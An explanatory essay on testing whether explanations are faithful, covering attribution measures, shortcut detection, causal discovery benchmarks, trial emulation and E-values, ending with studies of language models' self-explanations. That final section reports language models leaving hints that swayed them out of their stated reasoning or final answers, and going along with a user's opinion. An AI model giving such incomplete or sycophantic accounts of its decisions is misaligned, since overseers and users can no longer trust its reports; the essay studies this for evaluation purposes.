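Ordinary models have no planted features to check an explanation against, so most tests of them remove features instead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three widely used measures. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave, and let R be the set of features that an explanation names.

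- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept). A low value is good, because the named features support the output by themselves.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed). A high value is good, because the output depended on the named features.
- Infidelity = E( (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ). Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and φ · I is the drop in score that the attributions predict. A low value is good.

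All three depend on what "removed" means. A loan file with a blank where the income should be, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop only because the input is unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of the changes and the model was trained to handle changes of that kind.

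Another remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from the data and train the model again. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that in ROAR, a 2019 benchmark of this kind, many popular methods ranked features no better than chance. But the retrained model is a different model. If a lender's model relied on bankruptcies and the lender deletes them from the data, the new model may rely on arrears instead and predict just as well.

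Researchers can also test explanations by changing a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of turning those features up or down. SHAP's importance values correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the signs of its attributions did not reliably match the direction of the effects.

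### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or arrears on file, and an applicant has both. The refusal score is 1 if either entry is on her file and 0 otherwise. The lender could explain the refusal by citing the bankruptcy, the arrears or both.

| Reasons named | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness |
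|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 0 (best) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
| Arrears | 1 | 0 (best) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
| Both | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 | 1 (best) |

The explanation "bankruptcy" gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the model refuses applicants for a bankruptcy alone. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse this applicant over her arrears if the bankruptcy were removed. Both scores are correct, since the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal but not necessary for one. An applicant who takes the letter to mean that she would have got the loan without the bankruptcy may spend years waiting for it to leave her file, and then be refused over the arrears.

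Naming both reasons does best on both measures here. But an explanation that names every input always does well on them, so a fair comparison has to be between explanations that name the same number of reasons. If the letter has room for only one reason, it can't pass the comprehensiveness test, whichever reason it names.

Infidelity gives a third answer, which depends on the changes the tester chooses. If the tester removes one entry at a time, the score does not change, so attributions of 0 for bankruptcy and 0 for arrears have a perfect infidelity of 0. The Shapley values, 1/2 each, predict a drop of 1/2 each time and have an infidelity of 1/4. If the tester also removes both entries together, and makes all three changes equally often, the score drops by 1 when both are removed. The Shapley values predict that drop exactly, so their infidelity falls to 1/6, while that of the zero attributions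 rises to 1/3. Attributions of 1/3 each have an even lower infidelity, 1/9, but 1/3 has no obvious meaning for anyone reading the letter.

This situation is common wherever one serious sign is enough to settle the decision. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* describes a hospital triage case in which a patient is having continuous seizures and is also in shock. Either sign alone makes the model almost certain that the patient needs immediate care. Deleting one word at a time underestimated the influence of one sign, while methods that delete words in groups detected the influence of both.

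### Why the measures disagree

The measures can also contradict one another even without an either-or rule. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs that gives a case a score of 20. Removing one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compare three sets of attributions and treat the two highest-ranked inputs in each as the reasons given.

| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
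|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner. A company that can choose its own measure can therefore influence which explanation counts as faithful.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues defend the third possibility, that everyone requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but this requirement is incomplete. Only claims can be accurate, and a list of reasons doesn't specify which claim it makes. For example, listing "bankruptcy" can mean that the bankruptcy was enough for the decision or that it was necessary. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form to show the choices involved: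 which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

On this account, no further experiment will reveal the right measure, so someone has to justify choosing one for a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of grounds for the choice: explanatory (the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain), institutional (the rules on what it must disclose) and normative (the purposes it serves). If an applicant wants to find errors on her file, that purpose is a reason to choose a measure that scores explanations higher for naming entries whose correction would change the result. But the simplest measure of that kind fails under the either-or rule, because correcting one entry does not change the result. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer no general rule. In their case study of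 American credit notices, the three grounds are enough to settle some choices but not others.

The account is convincing for the bankruptcy example, where each verdict follows from a different reading of the same word. But it covers only attributions and lists of reasons, and only tests that leave the model unchanged. It also doesn't justify choosing a measure after seeing the scores.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what should follow when an explanation fails such a test. Rudin objects that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan replies that science relies on deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that particles do not interact, and it works because their interactions make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. An explanation could also succeed if it distorted only what made no difference to the decision. Sullivan finds that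 leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail even by this fairer standard.

A change in a faithfulness score also does not necessarily mean that a model's fairness or other qualities have changed. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a classifier on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The penalty changed neither accuracy nor the disparities between groups, but it made the sufficiency of SHAP explanations worse in all five training runs. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs did the same.

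### How often explanation methods disagree

Explanations from different methods also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared such explanations for the same predictions. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradicted one another across four real-world datasets. On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, sharing 95% of their top features, and their rankings correlated at 0.90.

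LIME and KernelSHAP should agree because they work in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes more generally that methods in close agreement can all be wrong, and that a single method can give conflicting explanations when someone changes its settings, such as the reference input.

Disagreement between explanation methods is also ambiguous, because many of them compute different quantities. A gradient measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in an input, while a SHAP value is one input's share of the score, so the two can differ while both are correct. If two versions of the same calculation differ, however, there is a fault, or at least too small a sample.

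Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, of SHAP values from models that made identical predictions. The correlation was 0.55 between neural networks and lower between models of different kinds, such as trees and linear models. Models can reach the same output in different ways, so this disagreement is not a failure of SHAP. But if a bank replaces its model, an applicant could get the same refusal with different reasons, even though her file has not changed.

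### Plausibility as a test

Many researchers compare explanations with human ones instead of choosing among faithfulness measures. They ask doctors to outline the tumour or readers to underline the decisive words, then measure the overlap with what the method highlights. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 assessed plausibility, more than any of the review's other eleven criteria.

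An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because people and models can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose a network detects tumours by reading a label that one hospital prints on its scans. A map that highlights the tumour will get a high plausibility score and a map that highlights the label a low one, even though only the second is faithful to the model. Developers who select methods by this score will tend to choose those that hide the fault. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* warns especially about plausible explanations of wrong decisions, because they persuade people to accept decisions they should object to.

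A low score is just as hard to interpret. If a map for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky, either the model relied on the sky or the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that nobody can tell which by inspection. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods performed significantly worse than radiologists. Here too, the methods may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have relied on the wrong parts of the image.

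Defenders reply that explanations exist for people, who judge each other's explanations by whether they make sense. Plausible explanations are easier to understand and make users more willing to trust a particular decision. An explanation that matches human reasons can also be a sign that the model has learned sensible features and predicts well. The critics accept much of this, including these effects on understanding and trust. But they reply that an implausible explanation, such as "the model read the hospital's label", can also be clear, and that trust helps only when the decision is right.

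They also accept a limited use for plausibility. If explanations look sensible when a model is right and odd when it is wrong, their plausibility helps users decide when to overrule it. The link between plausibility and correct decisions then needs testing, because a high average plausibility score does not establish it. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlighted words were a useful warning signal but did not show how it reached its answers.

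Developers can also legitimately use human reasons to train models to rely on the right evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on data with a planted shortcut. Some made explanations more plausible but improved faithfulness less consistently. Another made the model more resistant to the shortcut but its explanations less faithful. The paper concludes that neither plausibility nor resistance to shortcuts can replace a direct test of faithfulness. A model may rely on the wrong evidence even when its explanation is faithful.

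### Flaws that nobody planted

In a planted test, the researchers know what to look for, but a developer usually does not. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues imitated the developer's position by comparing maps from models with and without the planted flaw on ordinary images that lacked the tag. For the hand X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75, so they gave almost no warning. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the study's own rule of thumb. Those maps did differ, but a developer has no clean version of the model to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the image.

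They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had no warning about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations lowered their ratings but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had a warning, only the group that used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how far a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, so someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can test for it.

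In a reply to the study published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concluded that some may be effective after all. Later methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, group the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and let people listen to them. This reliably exposed learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. Listeners did not need to suspect laughter beforehand, which is an advance on inspecting one map at a time.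 But the researchers still chose datasets where they could control which sounds occurred together.

Explanations have also exposed flaws that nobody planted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that they have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failures in accurate models. For example, LIME revealed that the classifier of religious posts relied on message headers. Such examples show that the methods can work, but not how many flaws they missed. Tests with planted flaws can measure a success rate, but only for the kinds of flaw researchers thought to plant, most of which are visible marks or separate sounds. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A method could find every planted watermark and still miss that flaw, because the type of scanner may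 affect the whole image and leave no single spot to highlight.

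## Tests of causal estimates against known answers

Researchers can test causal methods, as they can test explanations, on cases where they already know the right answer. They usually test two tasks separately. Causal discovery tries to find the causal graph from data. Effect estimation assumes a graph, often without drawing it, and calculates how much changing one variable would alter another. A bank that wants to give causal advice to loan applicants needs both.

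### What records can reveal about a graph

Suppose a bank's records show job losses, arrears and court claims for debt. Of the borrowers who lost a job, 80% have arrears, compared with 20% of the others. Court claims are on file for 60% of borrowers with arrears and 10% of those without, whether or not they lost a job. Across all borrowers, however, 50% of those who lost a job have a court claim, compared with 20% of the rest. Job loss and court claims are therefore related overall but independent conditional on arrears, and such patterns can rule out some causal graphs.

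| Graph | Job loss and claims related overall? | Related among borrowers with arrears? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss → arrears → claim | Yes | No |
| Claim → arrears → job loss | Yes | No |
| Job loss ← arrears → claim | Yes | No |
| Job loss → arrears ← claim | No | Yes |

The records rule out the last graph. If job loss and court claims were separate causes of arrears, they would be unrelated overall. But they would be related among borrowers in arrears, because a borrower in arrears who had kept her job would be more likely to have had a court claim than one who had lost it.

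The other three graphs fit the records equally well but imply different actions for the bank. Clearing arrears would prevent court claims under the first and third graphs but not under the second. If dates showed that the job losses came before the arrears, only the first graph would be possible.

Even this much elimination needs assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders and that variables are never independent merely because two effects exactly cancel. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the second assumption, called faithfulness, is untestable.

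Some methods choose among the remaining graphs by assuming more about the equations. LiNGAM assumes that all effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. If both assumptions hold and there are no hidden confounders, the data determine the whole graph. If the effects are linear but the noise is normally distributed, the data generally do not determine the direction of the arrows.

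### Tests on simulated data

Most tests of causal discovery use simulations. Researchers write a causal model, generate data from it and check whether a method can recover its graph from the data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Most of the systems were random, but 100 imitated operations in fields such as credit and healthcare, and another 100 used scientific formulas. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that it found. A perfect score is 1.

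| Method | Random systems | Operations | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (a network trained in advance on many causal systems) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GIES (searches for the best-fitting graph) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC (tests for conditional independence) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Control: regression in random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The control puts the variables in a random order and predicts each one from those before it, so it can find related pairs but sets their direction at random. PC, a classic method, scored little better. Part of the control's score, though, comes from drawing far too many arrows. On the operational systems it averaged 93 errors per graph, against 34 for PC and 27 for FoundCause.

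Experimental data helped some methods but not others. When interventions supplied 200 of the 1,000 rows, GIES's F1 score on the formula systems rose from 0.47 to 0.52, but the score of IGSP, another search method, fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

FoundCause's lead is hard to interpret because the network was trained in advance, possibly on systems much like those in the test. Li and colleagues have so far published only half of their systems and plan to add new ones, since any public test can end up in the training data of later models.

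Simulated data can also reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. Suppose A has a variance of 1 and B := 1.5 × A + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. If C depends on B in the same way, its variance is about 8.3. Variance grows from cause to effect, so anyone can guess the causal order by sorting the variables by variance. In the simulations that Reisach and colleagues examined, which followed common practice, more than 94% of causal paths on average led from a lower variance to a higher one.

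A deliberately naive program that sorts variables by variance, then predicts each from those before it, matched two leading methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. On data rescaled to give every variable the same variance, NOTEARS and the better version of GOLEM did far worse. Variances in real data depend on the choice of units. A bank that records incomes in pence instead of pounds multiplies their variance by 10,000, but this should not change conclusions about what causes what.

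However, rescaling does not remove every clue to causal direction. In a simulated chain of causes, the correlations between neighbouring variables tend to get stronger further down the chain, which is enough to guess the direction correctly more often than by chance.

Other features of simulations also make the methods look better than they would on real data. *Composable Causality* (2026) acknowledges that its tests used the true graph to tune each method's settings, which is impossible outside a simulation. Good results may not carry over to other simulations either. In *CausalProfiler* (2025), a version of LiNGAM was the best of three methods on small systems but did much worse on larger ones, although the data were still linear, as LiNGAM assumes. When simulated data meet a method's assumptions, poor results are therefore a serious warning, but good results are only weak evidence that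 the method will work on a bank's records.

### Physical and biological systems

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two machines built to produce real data with largely known causes. One is a tunnel with a lamp, rotating polarising filters and light sensors, and the other is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure gauges. A computer can set most of the variables, so the researchers could check their causal graphs with randomised experiments.

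In the light tunnel, two discovery methods found the strong, linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the sensors. Both did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the filters and the weak effects of some small extra lights. One of them, which used only observational data, returned 12 equally plausible graphs. In the wind tunnel, a method for data recorded over time did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

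The chambers also let researchers compare simulated and real data directly. Gamella and colleagues tested a program that searches for the formula behind a set of measurements. It found the correct law for polarised light in every run on simulated data, but on real measurements from the tunnel its answer depended on the random starting point.

Hidden causes make the task harder. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used the light tunnel to test methods for tracing a fault to its source. When the true source was among the recorded variables, the best method scored 100%. When the researchers hid the source and asked for the variables it directly affected, that method scored 50%. The paper's own method scored 88% and 87% on the two tests, respectively.

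A chamber has a few dozen variables and well-understood physics, so success there may not carry over to a hospital. Biology offers more complicated tests with less certain answers. One widely used dataset, described in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026), contains measurements of 11 signalling proteins in 853 cells. Its "true" graph is the network that biologists generally accept, so a method could lose points for finding a real effect that they have missed. On these proteins, Reisach and colleagues found that variance revealed almost nothing about the causal order and that the methods no longer ranked clearly, as they had in simulations. They concluded that current methods may do no better than naive ones on real data.

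A bank should therefore treat a graph learned from its files as a list of hypotheses for its staff to check before the bank uses the graph for causal SHAP or advice to applicants.

### Comparing records with randomised trials

For effect estimation, a better test is to estimate a drug's effect from ordinary medical records and compare the result with a randomised trial of the same drug. The trial is a useful benchmark because it assigns treatments by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

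Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023) reported the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which did this for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team searched American insurance claims for patients who would have qualified and had started one of the two treatments. They matched patients with similar propensity scores, the estimated probability of receiving the drug given more than 100 recorded characteristics. This serves the same purpose as comparing borrowers within income groups. The team publicly registered each plan before analysing outcomes.

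The results in the table are hazard ratios, which compare how often an event happens in two groups over time. A ratio of 0.87 means the event rate was 13% lower with the drug.

| Trial | Records before matching | Records after matching | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
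| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

For LEADER, matching removed most of the error. For IMPACT, the records still suggested that the treatment was harmful (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.23), although the trial had found a benefit (0.80 to 0.90). Confidence intervals reflect only random error, so the narrow interval for the records did not reveal that the estimate was wrong.

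Across the project, the correlation between the trial results and the estimates from records was 0.82, and 66% of the estimates fell within the trial's confidence interval. The team had chosen trials that seemed possible to imitate, so these figures are closer to a best case than an average. For two trials, the team finished its analysis before the trial results were published, and both estimates agreed with the results. One of those agreements means little, because the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, wide enough to include almost any estimate.

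The largest successor, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation was lower, at 0.58. In 79% of the pairs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but this is easily the case when estimates are imprecise. The two sources agreed fully on statistical significance in only half of the pairs. On average, the estimates from records were just 3% lower than those from trials, but the ratios were 24% too low for blood clots in veins and 20% too high for respiratory outcomes.

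Researchers may also have come closer to the trial results because they knew them in advance. Every study in the review imitated a trial whose results were already published, and only 35% had a public protocol or registration. Researchers whose estimates disagreed with the trial may have been less likely to publish them.

Results in cancer research look worse. *Target trial emulation in oncology* examined 21 comparisons, and only nine agreed with the trial on both statistical significance and effect size.

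### What predicts disagreement

In both large studies, the best predictor of agreement between observational and trial results was how closely the researchers could imitate the trial. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.93 for the 16 closest imitations and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team devised this classification after seeing the results. Wang and colleagues applied similar criteria to their larger collection and found a correlation of 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations.

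Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked for specific reasons in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Three differences accounted for nearly all of the disagreement beyond chance:

- Treatment began in hospital, which insurance claims do not show.
- The trial made patients stop some of their existing medicines, which doctors would not normally do.
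- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it too soon.

On this account, the estimates from records were reasonable answers to a slightly different question. That would be good news for causal methods, because researchers can spot such differences in advance. But Heyard and colleagues chose the three differences from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, and they call their analysis exploratory. In the larger review, the best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement, though some of the rest was chance. Wang and Schneeweiss caution that design differences, chance and hidden confounders are hard to separate.

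### Why one match does not vouch for another

According to Duke University (2022), the RCT-DUPLICATE team hoped that consistent agreement with trial results would justify confidence in later analyses of questions that no trial had addressed. A good record on similar questions is a reason for some trust, but matching patients works only if no unrecorded difference between the groups affects the outcome. Whether that is true depends on the drugs, the outcome and how doctors prescribe.

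Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, show that an estimate from patient records can be close to a trial's result on one outcome and far from it on another. They imitated a trial of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, using patients on an older diabetes drug, sitagliptin, in place of the placebo group. For the main outcome, which combined heart attack, stroke and death, the hazard ratio was 0.68 in the records and 0.74 in the trial. For death alone, it was 0.58 in the records and 1.05 in the trial, so the same patients, records and matching showed a large reduction in deaths that the trial had not found. Krüger and colleagues suspect that doctors tended not to prescribe semaglutide to patients they expected to die soon.

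The researchers responded by leaving death out of the main outcome in their later comparison of these two drugs. They kept it when they compared semaglutide with a newer drug, tirzepatide, for which no direct trial existed. They did so because an imitation of a different tirzepatide trial had matched that trial's result for deaths, and they expected prescribing to be similar. This judgement is sensible, but the earlier match could not test it.

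They also checked abdominal hernias and a nerve problem in the lower back, which none of the drugs should affect, and found no differences between the groups, even for semaglutide and sitagliptin. A hidden illness can shorten life without causing hernias, so this kind of check can miss an important confounder.

The 106 comparisons all concern health treatments, 93% of them drugs, so a bank cannot use them to tell how often its own estimates of what makes borrowers repay are right.

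Matching the known average effect is also not enough to guide decisions about individuals. If a drug helps half of patients and harms the other half equally, its average effect is zero. A model could get that average right and still recommend the drug to the wrong half. To test the model in use, a hospital could randomly choose which patients' doctors see its recommendations, then compare how the two groups fare. A lender or benefits office could do the same with its own cases.

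### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Where there is no trial to compare with, researchers can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce a result by itself. One common measure, the E-value, starts from a risk ratio R above 1:

E = R + √(R · (R − 1))

A confounder could account for the whole result if it were E times as common in one group as in the other and multiplied the risk of the outcome by E. If it is weaker in one of these respects, it has to be stronger in the other. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted before E is calculated, so 0.5 becomes 2.

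In the earlier example of irregular incomes, 34% of borrowers with arrears defaulted, against 16% of those without, which gives a risk ratio of 2.1 and an E-value of 3.7. Irregular income was four times as common among borrowers with arrears and made default four times as likely. Both figures exceed 3.7, so irregular income could explain the whole difference, and in that example it did.

The semaglutide results show what the measure cannot do. Their hazard ratios can stand in for risk ratios because the events were rare.

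| Outcome | Estimate from records | Trial result | E-value of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Stroke | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Death | 0.58 | 1.05 | 2.8 |

The estimate for death was the only one that clearly disagreed with the trial, even though it had the highest E-value. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away an estimate, not whether such a confounder exists. Suppose an unrecorded illness multiplied the risk of death by 20 and affected 6% of the sitagliptin patients but only 1% of the semaglutide patients. Even if semaglutide had no effect on deaths, the ratio would be about 0.56, close to the estimate from the records.

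Judging whether such an illness is likely requires knowing how doctors prescribe. The E-value also covers only hidden confounders. An estimate can be just as wrong because insurance claims record the outcome badly or patients stop taking the drug after a few months.

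## The reasons language models give and the causes of their decisions

Language models can give fluent reasons for their decisions, and readers easily mistake these for a record of how the model decided. Checks are therefore necessary, and they are easier than in medicine because anyone who can use a language model can change its input and run it again. A doctor cannot rerun a patient's life with a different drug, which is why hidden confounders are so hard to rule out.

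A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. If a bank gives a language model a loan application and asks for a decision with reasons, the model produces both in this way. Reasons written after the decision cannot have influenced it. If the model writes the reasons first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning, the decision may depend on them. But the application is still part of the input, so details the reasons never mention can affect the decision directly.

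Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write this as two equations:

decision = f(input, U₁)
explanation = g(input, decision, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ stand for all other influences, such as tendencies the model acquired in training. One network computes both functions, but g's output need not mention the parts of the input that affected f's output.

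### Changing one factor

The basic test of a model's explanation is to change one factor in the input and see whether the decision changes. If it does, testers check whether the explanation mentions that factor. The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which found that biasing details in a prompt could influence a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

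In an example from Cheah and colleagues, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a language model has to choose whether Jordan did this "to be helpful" or "to take credit". It chooses "to be helpful". When the testers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the answer changes to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy, so one that still describes a generous colleague is unfaithful.

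This reasoning assumes that the model would have repeated its first answer if nothing had changed. Many models generate words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but Cheah and colleagues switched the randomness off.

Phi-CCT is the correlation, across inserted phrases, between whether a phrase changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose testers make 200 insertions, of which 100 change the decision. If the explanations mention 80 of those 100 and 15 of the other 100, the correlation is about 0.65. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores zero. If the test looked only at insertions that changed the decision, a model could pass by mentioning everything.

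Even a perfect score covers only the factors that the testers thought to change, as with tests that plant shortcuts in images. A model could disclose every inserted word and still not mention that it relied on an applicant's postcode.

### Hints that the answer leaves out

Many recent tests include a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. The tests often use reasoning models, which write a long passage of "thinking" before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them. Their faithfulness was as low as 25% for some types of hint.

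The thinking text and the final answer can differ greatly. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often each one acknowledged the hint, and three models stood out:

| Model | Thinking text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A keyword search in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found a smaller but still large gap between the thinking text (87.5%) and the answers (28.6%). An auditor who can read the thinking text may therefore find an influence that an applicant who sees only the answer would miss. But the Anthropic study found omissions in the thinking text too. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

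These percentages depend heavily on how the responses are scored. In *Lie to Me*, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the responses faithful overall, while a procedure that combined keyword patterns with another model rated 82.6% faithful. For sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user's opinion, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points. A response can mention a hint without stating that it decided the answer, and the two procedures can classify such responses differently. Faithfulness rates from studies with different scoring methods are therefore hard to compare.

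*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts. Excluding sentences that named a source for the answer, the reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning from two runs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. This suggests that the models would have given much of the same reasoning for either answer. However, a similarity score for whole passages may barely change when a "not" reverses the argument.

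Another approach is to have a model explain its decision with a counterfactual, a changed input that would have led it to a different answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own answer with as small an edit as possible, and then classified the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. A successful edit correctly shows a change that alters the model's answer, but producing one may require little self-knowledge. To turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, a model can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which would change the answer of almost any competent classifier.

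Asking the models to name their key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but it also tended to make the edits less likely to change the answer. A tester who judged the explanations by how closely they resembled human reasons would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

### A clinical test and its 23.3%

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied the test to medicine. They gave six language models 150 questions from a set based on the American medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five answers. Each model chose an answer and cited clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then removed the mentions of one cited concept from the question and asked again. On average, this changed the answer in only 23.3% of cases.

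One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and so chose a low level of parathyroid hormone as its answer. The answer stayed the same when the jaw and palate findings were removed from the question, but changed to a sign of a blocked bowel when the heart defect was removed. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the heart defect was a real cause of the answer and that the facial features were "cited-but-unused".

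The second conclusion does not follow. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has at least three of its five typical signs. If a patient has exactly three, removing any one changes the diagnosis, so an explanation that cites those signs scores 100%. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four and the diagnosis stays the same, so an explanation that cites them scores 0%. The model uses the signs in the same way for both patients, but the second score is lower because the evidence is stronger. The same problem arose earlier with bankruptcy and arrears, where each reason was sufficient, so neither was necessary. Exam questions often describe several signs of the same disease, so the measure probably understates how much the models used the concepts they cited.

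The measure also misses changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. Removing the cleft palate from a case could lower the model's probability for DiGeorge syndrome from 95% to 60%, and the palate would still count as unused. Removing concepts in groups, or recording probabilities, would have revealed more.

Randomness pushes the result the other way. Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times and recorded how often a model gave the same answer. The table compares the remaining share with the share of removals that changed the answer. (The figures for the six models average 25%, slightly above the overall 23.3%.)

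| Model | Different answer on a plain repeat | Different answer after removing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If the models answered the altered questions with the same randomness, removing a concept changed OpenBioLLM's answers little more than asking again would have. Most of the changes in MedGemma's answers do seem to come from the removal. It is also unclear what the researchers removed in the worked example, because two of the three concepts they count as causes, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function, are the model's own conclusions and are not named in the printed summary of the case.

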